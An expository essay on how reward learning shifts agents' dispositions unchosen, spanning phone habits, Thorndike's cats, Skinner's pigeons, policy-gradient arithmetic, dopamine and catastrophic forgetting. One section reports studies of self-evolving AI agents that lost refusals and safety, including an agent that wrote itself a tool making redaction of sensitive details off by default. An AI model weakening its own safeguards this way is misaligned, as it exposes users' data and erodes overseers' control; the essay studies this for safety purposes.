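# How Learning Changes an Agent's Dispositions Without Its Choosing

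## Background: policies, dispositions and unchosen change

Learning can change how an agent tends to act without the agent choosing the change. This happens in animals, people and machines. A rat that finds food behind the left-hand door tries that door more often afterwards, even though it went through to get food, not to develop a preference for left-hand doors. Similarly, a language model whose answer earns a high score becomes more likely to give answers like it.

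Checking a phone is an everyday example. While a woman's father is in hospital, she checks her phone every few minutes, and with good reason, since the ward may send news. He recovers and goes home. Four months later, while waiting for the kettle, she finds that she has picked up her phone, though she expects no message from anyone.

People do behave like this, often without noticing. For *Why Are Smartphones Disruptive?*, Heitmayer had 37 people in their twenties wear small cameras at eye level, which recorded over 200 hours of film and 1,130 phone interactions. Users started 89% of the interactions themselves, without being prompted by a notification. One participant, watching her footage, said she didn't even remember picking the phone up. The film shows what people do now but gives little evidence of how they came to do it. *Exploring the psychological dynamics of intensive smartphone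 use among university students* makes the same reservation about its interviews, since students' descriptions of their checking as automatic cannot establish that repetition made it so.

### The terms, applied to the phone

A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action an agent might take in each situation. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with learning from reward, where π(a|s) usually denotes the probability of action a in situation s. The woman's policy has an entry for "kettle on, no message expected". Suppose that before her father's illness this entry gave a 10% probability of checking the phone and 90% of leaving it alone, and that it now gives 60% and 40%.

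She would sincerely describe herself differently, as someone who checks when she is expecting something. The *effective policy* is the one she actually follows, including its habits, slips and random variation, rather than the one she would endorse or describe. Learning acts on the effective policy because an agent can learn only from the consequences of actions it takes.

A *disposition* is a stable tendency to act in a certain way when a certain kind of situation arises. Philosophers distinguish a disposition's stimulus condition from its manifestation. For a fragile glass, the stimulus is being struck and the manifestation is breaking. The simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is that a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about. A glass can therefore be fragile for a century without breaking. One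 well-known difficulty with this analysis is that a disposition can be *masked*. A glass wrapped in packing material would survive a blow, although most people would still call it fragile. If the woman locks her phone in a drawer for a week, she will not check it, but she may well still have the tendency to do so.

A *habit* is a behaviour that a situation triggers and that continues even when the agent no longer wants its outcome. In *Habits make smartphone use more pervasive*, Oulasvirta, Rattenbury and colleagues (2011) identified a "checking habit" in phone users, a quick look at the screen triggered by places, moods or preceding actions, and they warned against equating habits with frequent behaviour. The woman checked very frequently while her father was ill, but she did it for the news. The kitchen case looks like a habit because the kettle alone is now enough to make her check. A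 habit is not always a fault. *When Digital Connectivity Drivers Meet Digital Disconnection* treats phone habits as a product of the mind conserving attention, while allowing that they can continue after the original reward has weakened or disappeared.

A *value* is a broader disposition to weigh some outcomes above others across many situations. Perhaps the months of checking have left the woman caring more about being up to date and less about finishing a conversation. That would show at dinner, at work and on holiday, and in what she was willing to give up. Leaving the phone upstairs is a rough way to tell a habit from a changed value. If she has only a habit, she will probably stand by the kettle and think about something else, but if her values have changed, she may well go and fetch the phone.

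*Drift* is a cumulative change in dispositions or values that nobody chose. It can be good or bad, since people drift into kindness as well as into bad temper. Judging whether a change is an improvement requires a standard separate from this definition.

### Who chose the change

In contrast to the phone example, someone who practises piano scales for an hour a day wants to be changed. They have no interest in the scales themselves, but practise so that in a year's time they can find the notes without attending to their fingers. Here the agent chooses the act because of how it will change them.

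Even a deliberate change can alter an agent in ways it did not choose. In *Opting*, the philosopher Ullmann-Margalit distinguished large decisions that transform the person who makes them from both conversion and drifting. A discussion of the problem on OUPblog uses the example of adopting a child. Becoming a parent may raise the value a person places on being a parent enough to outweigh drawbacks that would have been decisive before. The person chose to become a parent, but it is much less clear that they chose their new values, or whether they should have decided by the old values or the new ones.

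The woman chose to check her phone each time, and at first this was sensible, but she did not choose the effect that checking had on her. Each check was a *reinforcement event*, an occasion on which a reward or penalty changes the learner. A message from the ward made her a little more likely to check again. She was not weighing that effect when she reached for the phone, and on any single occasion it was too small to be worth weighing.

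A language model in training chooses neither the act nor the effect. Its trainers decide which texts it will see and which answers to reward, and a program then carries out an *update*, which changes the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output). In some kinds of training, the model itself produces the answers that the program rewards, which makes its case closer to that of the woman with the phone. But the model still does not decide to enter training or what the score will be.

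The trainers often choose only part of the change. They select a dataset and a scoring rule with some purpose in mind, but the update can also alter dispositions they did not intend to change.

### How a language model is made

A developer first trains a network on an enormous body of text to predict which fragment of text comes next. The resulting model continues documents fluently but is not yet much of an assistant. Later training, called *post-training*, shapes how it behaves. This usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Each update raises the probability of the example, given the question. *DPO* (direct preference optimization) uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization) has the model write a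 group of answers to the same question, scores them, and makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable and the rest less probable. GRPO is a form of *on-policy learning* because it learns from actions sampled from the learner's own current policy. SFT ordinarily is not, since its examples come from elsewhere. In the vocabulary of policies, the situation throughout this training is the text so far, and the action is the next fragment or, on a coarser view, the whole answer.

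Two experiments show how much of the resulting change can be incidental. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same small Llama-3 model on two popular datasets and tracked its answers to questions about immigration. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and an older chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Bhatia and colleagues think the model probably picked up the older chatbot's tendency to give neutral, refusal-style replies. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks meant to teach a model to follow instructions, left that probability about the same but raised support for immigration by 15 points, though presumably nobody compiled the dataset for that purpose.

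Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied how training on a new task weakens a model's existing abilities. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. With SFT, the model improved at the new task but got worse at the old ones, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp loss. With GRPO on the same questions, the old abilities barely changed. A trainer who picks SFT for convenience may therefore also cause the model to forget a good deal.

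### Measuring drift

Comparing the probabilities of a learner's actions in the same fixed situations before and after learning shows whether its dispositions have changed. If the situations differ, a change in circumstances will look like a change in the agent. For example, the woman checked constantly during the hospital weeks, but anyone with her old policy might have done so too.

Bhatia and colleagues used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics. At each saved stage of training, the model answered every question five times. A second model, GPT-4o, estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these estimates to get three probabilities per topic. Drift is the difference between these probabilities at two stages. It is safer to treat the probabilities as a measure of which side the model takes in writing when asked, which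 is a disposition, than as a measure of the model's values, as the researchers do. They are still some evidence about values in the wider sense.

Where there are many actions, it helps to have a single number. The usual one is *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In words: draw actions from the old policy, ask how many times more probable the old policy made each one than the new policy does, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average the results. For the woman by the kettle, who went from 10% checking to 60%, the sum has two terms:

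- checking: 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.6) = −0.18
- leaving the phone alone: 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.4) = 0.73

The total is 0.55. Had her policy stayed the same, it would have been zero. With several situations, one averages over them.

This number can mislead because it depends on the order of comparison (averaging over the new policy's actions instead gives 0.75) and because it measures distance without direction. A person who moves from 50% checking to either 80% or 20% scores 0.22. For questions about values, where the direction of change is usually what matters, the plain differences that Bhatia and colleagues report are more informative.

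Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot elsewhere. A fitted curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-recognition problem and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, and some comparisons in which a larger divergence did not go with more forgetting. KL divergence therefore seems to be a reasonable warning sign of forgetting but a poor substitute for testing the behaviour one cares about.

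Testing a learner's dispositions can change them, a problem that does not arise with the philosophers' glass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes it live the moment anything touches it, so touching the wire to find out whether it is live makes it live. Philosophers call such dispositions *finkish*. A learner that keeps learning during a test is in much the same position, since each question is one more experience. The remedy is to switch learning off first. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) does this with software agents and also runs a twin of each agent that never learned. The twin matters because language models answer partly at random, so a single agent might behave differently on two days by chance.

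### Why alignment theory cares

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what their designers and users intend. Much of the practical work is testing systems before release. These tests measure the dispositions a system has at the time. Relying on the results later assumes that the system will keep those dispositions, but a system that learns may lose the ones that made it behave well.

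The assumption was fairly safe for a long time, at least between model versions. In 2025, Shenfeld and colleagues could still describe deployed models as largely static. However, an agent's policy depends on more than its parameters. Many agents now keep notes on past tasks, revise their own instructions and write themselves tools. Each of these edits changes the effective policy, even though the underlying model stays the same.

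The early results are concerning. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that received strategies distilled from its earlier work. Its rate of refusing harmful requests then fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that initially aligned models moved towards unaligned behaviour as rewarded deviations accumulated, and concludes that alignment is "not a static property".

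Das and colleagues offer the most careful comparison. Agents that learned on the job completed 47% of the later tasks, against 36% for twins that did not learn. The learners also failed 316 of 720 safety tests. The twins failed none, largely because the researchers had searched for cases in which only the learner failed. Across all the candidate tests that the search generated, the learners failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the twins failed 833 of 3,435 (24%). This smaller gap is more believable, though these candidates also came from a search for failures. None of the tasks asked the agents to become less safe, but one agent wrote itself a tool that turned the redaction of sensitive details from a default into an option that was off unless someone switched it on.

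## How a reward makes a behaviour more likely

In the late 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden crates and left food outside, in sight. A cat could open each crate with a simple act, such as clawing a wire loop, turning a button or pressing a lever. A young cat in a crate for the first time would bite the bars, squeeze at the gaps and claw at everything it could reach, until one of these movements happened to release the door. After the cat ate, Thorndike put it back in the crate.

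Escape times fell unevenly. One cat took 160 seconds to get out of the crate with the wire loop, then 30, 90 and 60 seconds on its next three attempts, and 7 on its twenty-fourth. If the cat had worked out the loop by its second attempt, it probably wouldn't have needed 90 seconds on its third, so it seems to have gradually become more likely to make the right movement rather than discovered the solution. Thorndike proposed that the pleasure of getting out "stamped in" the successful movement while the useless ones died away.

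A reward could strengthen a movement that had no sensible connection with the door. Thorndike released some cats whenever they licked themselves, and before long they began licking as soon as he put them in the box. Over many trials the lick dwindled to a quick turn of the head with a motion or two of the tongue. He had not set out to teach a smaller lick, and he could not explain the change.

In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) summarised these results as the *law of effect*. Other things being equal, when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with that situation, and so more likely when it recurs. Discomfort has the opposite effect, and greater satisfaction or discomfort produces a greater change. Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often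 acts to bring about or keep, so an experimenter can identify one without guessing at the cat's feelings.

Under Thorndike's law of effect, a response only has to come just before the satisfaction; it doesn't have to cause it. Thorndike thought the timing mattered a great deal. He imagined four boxes whose doors opened one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after a cat turned a button, and he expected the habit to form fastest with the first and almost certainly never with the last. He also thought it mattered how prominent the movement was, so a cat that nudged the button with its nose while clawing at a gap would learn less from its success.

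Falling escape times measure this process only indirectly. In *Science and Human Behavior*, Chapter 5, the psychologist B. F. Skinner objected that Thorndike's curves recorded the loss of other behaviour and so depended on how many different things a cat might do in a particular box. A cat with three useless movements to lose will seem to learn faster than a cat with ten, even if success strengthens the right movement equally in both.

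The box experiments also don't show whether a movement becomes more likely because it causes the reward or merely because it precedes the reward. Clawing the loop came just before the door opened and also caused it to open, so a cat would have behaved the same way whether it learned from cause or from sequence alone.

### Food on a timer

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner described eight hungry pigeons in cages where a clock swung a food hopper into place every 15 seconds, whatever the birds did. Six of them developed patterns of behaviour so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feeds, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies from side to side.

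Skinner thought the reason was usually obvious. The bird happens to be doing something when the hopper appears, so it tends to repeat the action, which makes it more likely to be doing the same thing the next time the hopper appears. With one bird, he lengthened the interval between feedings to a minute, and over many hours a sharp head movement became a hopping step. When he stopped the food altogether, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. He restored the hop with timed food, let it die out again, and then brought the food back. This time the bird began walking about the cage, and the hop never returned.

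On this account, a reward strengthens whatever behaviour came just before it, even if the two were unrelated. Skinner's experiment became a standard way to explain human superstition. But his evidence was mostly description, and he published only one mechanical record, of a bird hopping.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and observed the birds more closely. They gave four pigeons free food, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, while an observer pressed buttons to record which of 16 activities each bird was doing from second to second. Two classes of behaviour developed. *Interim activities*, such as turning in circles, flapping the wings and pecking at the floor, occurred just after food. Later in the interval, each bird began a *terminal response*, nearly always pecking at the wall around the hopper,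 and usually continued until the food arrived. The interim activities rarely occurred shortly before food, so food is unlikely to have reinforced them by accident.

The way the pecking developed is stronger evidence against Skinner's account. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the hopper opening than doing anything else, and they were also most often doing this when food arrived. This behaviour then stopped abruptly, and pecking at the wall replaced it. If a reward simply strengthened whatever behaviour came before it, putting the head in the hopper should have become more frequent. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, having never pecked in an earlier session.

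Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that the law of effect needed qualification. They proposed replacing it with two sets of principles, modelled on evolution by natural selection. Principles of variation would describe which behaviours a situation produces before any reward has strengthened them, and principles of reinforcement would describe how rewards then eliminate some of these behaviours. Pigeons peck at food, and a regular feeding schedule seems to make them peck in anticipation of it. Staddon and Simmelhag admitted that this explanation did not cover every case. One bird kept putting its head in the opening until they changed its schedule, and another researcher had got pigeons to peck a key by giving them relief from electric shock, although shock is not known to make pigeons peck.

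Later experiments mostly went against Skinner too. Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, found that the birds commonly stepped from side to side at the hopper wall, bumped it with the breast and swung the outstretched neck like a pendulum. This makes it doubtful that Skinner's two pendulum birds had picked up an arbitrary ritual. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) recount in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* that the pattern tended to appear even when Timberlake and Lucas had first trained the birds to peck or turn, and even when standing near the hopper in the last three seconds before food was due cancelled the delivery. They also review studies in which pigeons learned to peck a key for food and then received the food free at similar intervals. Pecking often fell almost to nothing, even though the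 first free deliveries must often have come just after a peck. People are not much more prone to the effect. In one experiment with three levers, three of the 20 students developed a consistent superstition.

In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection. Chapter 11*, Skinner stands by his original observation. He is "quite sure" of it, having repeated it many times, often as a lecture demonstration. Accidental reinforcement probably does happen, but it looks weaker and rarer than the textbook story suggests. Being close in time to a reward helps a behaviour, but the animal's nature and situation determine which behaviours are candidates, and some are so much more likely to begin with that a few coincidental rewards for others cannot outweigh the difference. On either account, the change is unchosen. Nobody arranged for the pigeons to peck the wall, and the pecking did not bring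 the food.

### The update for a simple learner

Reinforcement learning turns a version of the law of effect into arithmetic. The simplest case is a learner that faces one situation and has a few possible behaviours. It keeps a number for each behaviour, the behaviour's *logit*, and a *softmax* rule turns these numbers into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ exp(θ(c))

Here θ(a) is the logit of behaviour a, and the sum runs over every behaviour c. A higher logit means a higher probability. Because the probabilities must add up to one, a behaviour can become less likely just because another has become more likely. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged.

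The aim of training is to raise the average reward, J = Σ π(a) r(a), where r(a) is the reward for behaviour a. A program can do this by finding the slope of J with respect to each logit and moving the logit a little way uphill. The slope of log π(a) is the slope of π(a) divided by π(a), so the slope of J equals

Σ π(a) × r(a) × slope of log π(a)

This is the *policy gradient*, an average over behaviours drawn with the learner's own probabilities. The learner can therefore estimate it by behaving as it normally would and seeing what reward it gets, without knowing the rewards of behaviours it did not try. In practice, one subtracts a baseline b from the reward to make the estimate less noisy. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, write the resulting estimate as (r(a) − b) times the slope of log π(a).

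For a softmax policy, the slope of log π(a) is 1 − π(a) with respect to a's own logit and −π(c) with respect to the logit of any other behaviour c. One update then goes as follows. The learner draws a behaviour a from its policy and receives r(a). The program subtracts the baseline. With a step size of α, it changes a's own logit by

α × (r(a) − b) × (1 − π(a))

and the logit of every other behaviour c by

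−α × (r(a) − b) × π(c)

If the reward is above the baseline, the behaviour that occurred becomes more likely and all the others become less likely. If the reward is below the baseline, the reverse happens. In GRPO, the baseline is the average score of the group of answers.

To find the average change in a's logit, one adds up what happens on all the possible draws. With probability π(a) the learner draws a itself and the logit moves by α(r(a) − b)(1 − π(a)). With probability π(c) it draws some other behaviour c and the logit moves by −α(r(c) − b)π(a). Collecting the terms gives

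α × π(a) × [(r(a) − b) − Σ π(c)(r(c) − b)]

where the sum now includes a. The baseline appears once in each half of the bracket and cancels, leaving

average change in θ(a) = α × π(a) × (r(a) − average reward)

On average, a behaviour's logit rises if the behaviour earns more reward than the learner's current average, and the rise is larger the more often the learner already does it.

### A behaviour that loses ground on full reward

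In Thorndike's loop box, clawing the loop and biting it both opened the door. Suppose a cat that learns by this rule claws the loop with probability 0.6, bites it with probability 0.3 and squeezes at the bars with probability 0.1. Clawing and biting each earn a reward of 1 and squeezing earns 0, which makes the average reward 0.9. With a step size of 1 and a baseline of 0.9, the logits change like this:

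| Behaviour drawn | Probability | Claw logit | Bite logit | Squeeze logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claw | 0.6 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Bite | 0.3 | −0.06 | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Squeeze | 0.1 | +0.54 | +0.27 | −0.81 |
| Average change | | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.09 |

Applying the average changes gives new probabilities of about 0.614 for clawing, 0.298 for biting and 0.088 for squeezing. Biting has become slightly less likely, even though it opened the door every time and its logit went up.

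A behaviour's probability rises only if its logit rises by more than the average of all the logit changes, weighted by how common each behaviour is. Here that average is 0.036. Clawing gained 0.06, so it became more likely. Biting gained only 0.03, so it became less likely, although it differed from clawing only in that the cat started out doing it less often. In one step, the ratio of clawing to biting went from 2 to about 2.06. The section on how past behaviour narrows later learning covers how far this process can run and whether a learner can get back from it.

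Most of the change in the table comes from the failures, although they are only one draw in ten. They account for 0.054 of clawing's average gain of 0.06 and 0.027 of biting's 0.03. The successes were close to the baseline, so the learner changed very little after them. Skinner had a similar complaint about the escape curves, that an improvement in the successful movement may largely reflect the loss of the others.

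The same formula can describe the pigeons. With food on a timer, every behaviour earns the same reward, so r(a) always equals the average reward and the average change in every logit is zero, though a single bird may still change. If its baseline is zero and food counts as 1, each delivery strengthens whatever the bird was doing, and different birds will develop different rituals, as Skinner described. Chung and colleagues call learning with a low baseline *committal*, because it makes the agent more likely to repeat what it has just done, however good or bad that was. If the bird comes to expect the food, its baseline rises to 1 and the updates stop. But neither version explains why nearly all of Staddon and Simmelhag's birds ended up pecking at the hopper wall. The model would need to include a further tendency that food itself triggers.

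### The same rewards under another rule

Biting lost ground because of the rule, and a different rule gives a different result. The ordinary policy gradient treats a small change in any logit as a step of the same size. The *natural policy gradient* measures a step by how much it changes the policy itself. For a softmax policy, as Chung and colleagues show, the effect is to divide by the probability of the behaviour drawn. The logit of that behaviour changes by

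α × (r(a) − b) / π(a)

and the others can stay where they are. A behaviour that the learner rarely tries therefore gets a large push when it succeeds. Since the learner draws it with probability π(a), the two factors cancel and the average change is α × (r(a) − b).

The preferences for clawing and biting now rise by the same amount on average, which keeps their probabilities in the ratio of 2 to 1. Applying the average changes with a step size of 1 brings the probabilities to about 0.640 for clawing, 0.320 for biting and 0.039 for squeezing at the bars. Both successful behaviours have become more likely, and only squeezing has become less likely.

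For very small steps, the average path of the natural gradient follows an equation that biologists know as *replicator dynamics*:

rate of change of π(a) = π(a) × (r(a) − average reward)

In biology, π(a) is the share of a population that belongs to type a, and r(a) is that type's fitness. Types fitter than average spread, and two equally fit types stay in the same ratio. Staddon and Simmelhag's comparison between reinforcement and natural selection is exact for this kind of learner. The expression on the right-hand side gave the average change in the *logit* under the ordinary gradient, but here it gives the change in the probability itself, so the outcome differs.

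The 2 to 1 ratio holds only on average. A single natural-gradient update can be very large because it divides by a probability that may be tiny. Chung and colleagues show that the variance of the update can grow without limit as the policy approaches certainty.

A similar result applies to language models trained with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model that gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the starting model. The best policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. Gai and colleagues call this a reinforcement bias because correct answers that were already likely gain more percentage points, though a correct answer that was twice as likely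 as another stays twice as likely.

Gai and colleagues also prove that a correct answer is more likely to gain from training if the starting model already favoured it, because a trainer can reward only the answers that the model produces. Suppose the trainer samples eight answers to a question, and one correct answer has a 30% chance of appearing on each draw while another has a 1% chance. The first will appear at least once about 94% of the time, and the second about 8% of the time. Sampling may therefore favour one correct answer over another even when the objective would treat them equally.

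### Dopamine and the eligible synapse

The brain seems to have something much like "reward minus baseline". *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) reviews decades of recordings from midbrain neurons that release the chemical dopamine. When a monkey first gets a drop of juice after a light comes on, the juice is a surprise, and the neurons fire a short burst when it arrives. After many pairings, the burst comes at the light, and the juice itself hardly changes the firing. If the light comes on and no juice follows, firing dips. The firing of these neurons tracks the *reward prediction error*, which is the reward received minus the reward expected, whether it is positive or negative.

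This signal changes behaviour by changing connections between neurons. Many dopamine neurons project to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. The striatum also receives inputs from the cortex, which carry information about the animal's situation and what it is about to do. When one of these inputs helps make a striatal neuron fire, the synapse between them becomes *eligible*, meaning it holds a chemical trace of its recent activity. The trace usually fades within a second or two. In one large class of striatal neurons, dopamine that arrives before the trace fades strengthens the synapse. Dopamine has little effect if it arrives later or if the synapse was idle. The next time the animal is in that situation, the same inputs drive the same action a little more strongly. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* (Bogacz, 2020) notes that experiments have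 found dopamine altering striatal synapses as the theory predicts.

A short window would also explain why Thorndike thought that a shock ten or twenty seconds after a wrong move would have little or no effect on it. Animals do learn from rewards that come later than that. The shift of the dopamine burst from the juice to the light suggests that an early cue predicting the reward can trigger dopamine release while the synapse is still eligible for change.

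For a long time the evidence that dopamine causes learning was almost entirely correlational. Experiments that switch neurons on and off with light have since provided causal evidence. Nasser and colleagues describe one in which rats first learned that a cue, A, meant food, and then got the same food when A was presented together with a new cue, X. Rats normally learn little about X because A has already led them to expect the food, an effect known as *blocking*. But when the experimenters activated the rats' dopamine neurons as the food arrived, the rats later responded more to X. In another experiment, rats that had learned to expect one pellet after each of two cues saw both cues together and got two pellets, as they should have expected. Silencing the dopamine neurons during the meal made both cues less effective afterwards, as if the rats had received less food than they expected.

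These results fit the policy gradient well. A fully expected reward changes little in either case, just as a reward equal to the baseline changes no logits. Both processes act on what the learner did, and in both the size of each connection's change comes from multiplying a measure of surprise by a measure of how involved that connection was.

The likeness to gradient descent is weaker for the second measure. (Gradient descent is the general method of improving a network by following slopes, and the policy gradient is the same method pointed uphill.) When a developer trains a language model, the program works backwards through the whole network and calculates how much each parameter affected the probability of the answer. No synapse is known to have this information. A synapse changes depending on its own recent activity and on a dopamine signal that reaches many other synapses at the same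 time. Together, these changes may well push behaviour roughly uphill without calculating the slope.

The brain and language-model training also assign credit over different stretches of behaviour. In the brain, credit goes mainly to what was active just before the reward. In the simplest training of language models, one score applies to a complete answer, so an update raises the probability of the first sentence as much as the last. A pointless digression in a correct answer therefore becomes more likely too. If digressions do not help, this effect should average out over many samples, but any one update can reinforce behaviour that merely coincided with the reward, as Skinner thought happened with his pigeons.

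Dopamine also carries more information than a single number could. If a rat learns in another setting that a food has lost its value, it responds differently the next time it meets the cue for that food, even though it has never experienced the cue and the devalued food together. A simple running estimate of past reward could not produce this change, and Nasser and colleagues review evidence that dopamine signals draw on this richer kind of knowledge. Many dopamine neurons also respond to movement, and Bogacz proposes that some of them signal a departure from habit, an idea that matters for how repetition affects people.

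### What determines an update

In the formula, the change in a logit depends only on the behaviour that occurred, the current probabilities, the reward, the baseline and the step size. On the standard account, the change in a synapse depends only on recent activity and dopamine. The agent's goals can affect these inputs. The cat clawed because it wanted to get out, and food is rewarding to a pigeon only when the pigeon is hungry. But once the behaviour has occurred and the reward has arrived, neither process depends on whether the agent wants the tendency to become stronger. Whether the agent also comes to want the reward for its own sake is a separate question.

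Thorndike made much the same point in 1911, when he wrote that "The learning of an animal is an instinct of its neurones." He thought that learning follows whatever suits the neurones at the time, and that this can leave the animal as a whole worse off, as in the morphine habit. His theory of what neurones need has not lasted, but any account of learning has to explain how animals can learn habits that harm them.

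## How unrewarded behaviours weaken, and whether they disappear

Thorndike wrote that his cats' useless movements died away, and after enough trials a cat did go more or less straight to the loop. But a movement that has stopped may still return. Whether it can return depends partly on what made it stop, and a behaviour can weaken in at least four ways.

*Competition* weakens a behaviour when another behaviour in the same situation gets stronger. The probabilities of all the actions add up to one, so the cat's biting became less likely even though it had never failed to open the door. If the woman starts doing the crossword while the kettle boils, she will check her phone less often, even though nothing has made checking worse.

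Under *active penalty*, the behaviour occurs, the result falls below the baseline, and the update lowers the behaviour's own logit. Even a painless result can fall below the baseline, as when someone expecting a message finds an empty screen.

*Overwriting* happens because a learner uses the same parameters or synapses for many purposes, so a change that helps with one can interfere with another. Suppose the woman buys a phone that unlocks with a different gesture. After a month with it, she may fumble the old gesture on her old phone, even though it had always worked.

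*Passive decay is* loss through disuse, without new learning. A stored language model does not decay this way, since its parameters are the same numbers after a year on a disk. Many training programs apply *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, but only while the model is learning.

Each route leaves different evidence:

| Route | What has to happen | Evidence for it |
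|---|---|---|
| Competition | A rival behaviour gets stronger | The old behaviour returns when the rival is unavailable |
| Active penalty | The behaviour occurs and does worse than expected | It weakens after it occurs, and not while the learner is idle |
| Overwriting | The learner learns something else | It weakens even in situations that the new training never included |
| Passive decay | Time passes | It weakens in a learner that has done nothing at all |

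Most unrewarded behaviours weaken in several ways at once. A rat whose lever no longer delivers food is disappointed at every press, and it also has more time for grooming. Decay from disuse is the easiest to isolate, because one only has to wait. Disuse did little to weaken pecking in pigeons, at least. Skinner reported in *Science and Human Behavior* that they would still peck substantially six years after their last rewarded peck, which is about half a pigeon's lifetime.

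### Penalising an unlikely answer

A trainer who wants to get rid of a bad answer will naturally think of penalising it. Under the softmax update, a penalty lowers the logit of the penalised answer and raises the logit of every other answer in proportion to how likely that answer already is. Suppose a model gives four possible answers to a question, and a trainer penalises the rarest, D, with a step size of 1 and a reward one point below the baseline:

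| Answer | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | +0.70 | 80.3% |
| B | 20% | +0.20 | 13.9% |
| C | 9% | +0.09 | 5.6% |
| D | 1% | −0.99 | 0.2% |

D fell by less than one percentage point, but A rose by ten. The rest of A's gain came from B and C, which nobody had penalised. A second identical penalty raises A to 89% and leaves B at 8% and C at 3%.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) calls this the *squeezing effect*. Ren shows that, in a simple model, the penalised answer always becomes less likely, and whichever other answer was likeliest beforehand always becomes more likely. The remaining answers tend to lose more probability when one answer was already much likelier than the others, and when the penalised answer was already rare. If the trainer had penalised A, a common answer, instead of D, A would have fallen to about 60%, while B, C and D would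 all have risen.

On-policy learning rarely has this problem, because a learner that draws D once in a hundred attempts will rarely receive the penalty. In DPO, the rejected answer comes from a dataset, so the program can keep penalising it even after it has become rare. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) attributes the problem to these continued penalties. Many rejected answers are worth learning from, but once an answer is extremely unlikely, a further penalty teaches the model little and mostly shifts probability among the other answers. Similar shifts appear in ordinary logistic regression, so the effect is not limited to language models.

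Squeezing still occurs in Ren's experiments with DPO, even though DPO rewards a preferred answer each time it penalises a rejected one. In Ren's one-step calculation, a reward and a penalty of equal size cancel out, leaving the logits of all other answers unchanged. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that real answers are many fragments long. After the point where two answers diverge, each continues from a different text, so the reward for one no longer offsets the penalty on the other. Ren also points to effects that build up over many steps, which a one-step calculation cannot capture.

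The probability of D never reaches zero, however often the trainer repeats the penalty, because a softmax gives some probability to any answer with a finite logit. After two penalties it is about 0.04%. A test of a thousand answers would probably miss D, but the model would give it about 400 times in a million answers.

### Forgetting through new learning

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network sums that involved adding one, and then sums that involved adding two. It soon lost the ability to do the first set. Children who move on to adding two don't usually have this trouble, so the result was a problem for anyone who hoped such networks would explain human memory. McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic interference, and researchers now mostly call it *catastrophic forgetting*. The network stored all its sums in one set of connections,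 and training on the second set changed those connections without preserving what it had learned from the first.

This is overwriting, because nobody had penalised the ones and the twos were not rival answers to the same questions. How much overwriting occurs depends heavily on the training method. Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that a language model lost far more of its old abilities under SFT than under GRPO, built a toy version of the problem to find out why. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then continued with the digits alone and tracked the decline in its recognition of clothing. The digit task was to tell even from odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different policies could get full marks. SFT pushed the network towards one arbitrary policy among these, whereas reinforcement learning rewarded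 any correct label.

Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting. The KL divergence on the digits predicted how much the network forgot about clothing far better than the distance its parameters had moved, measures of which explained only 34% to 58% of the variation. A trainer can measure the KL divergence without knowing what else the model might forget. The researchers then worked out which labelling would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible divergence, and used it for SFT. The network forgot even less than it had with reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to lie in the policy it reaches, which SFT can also reach with the right examples.

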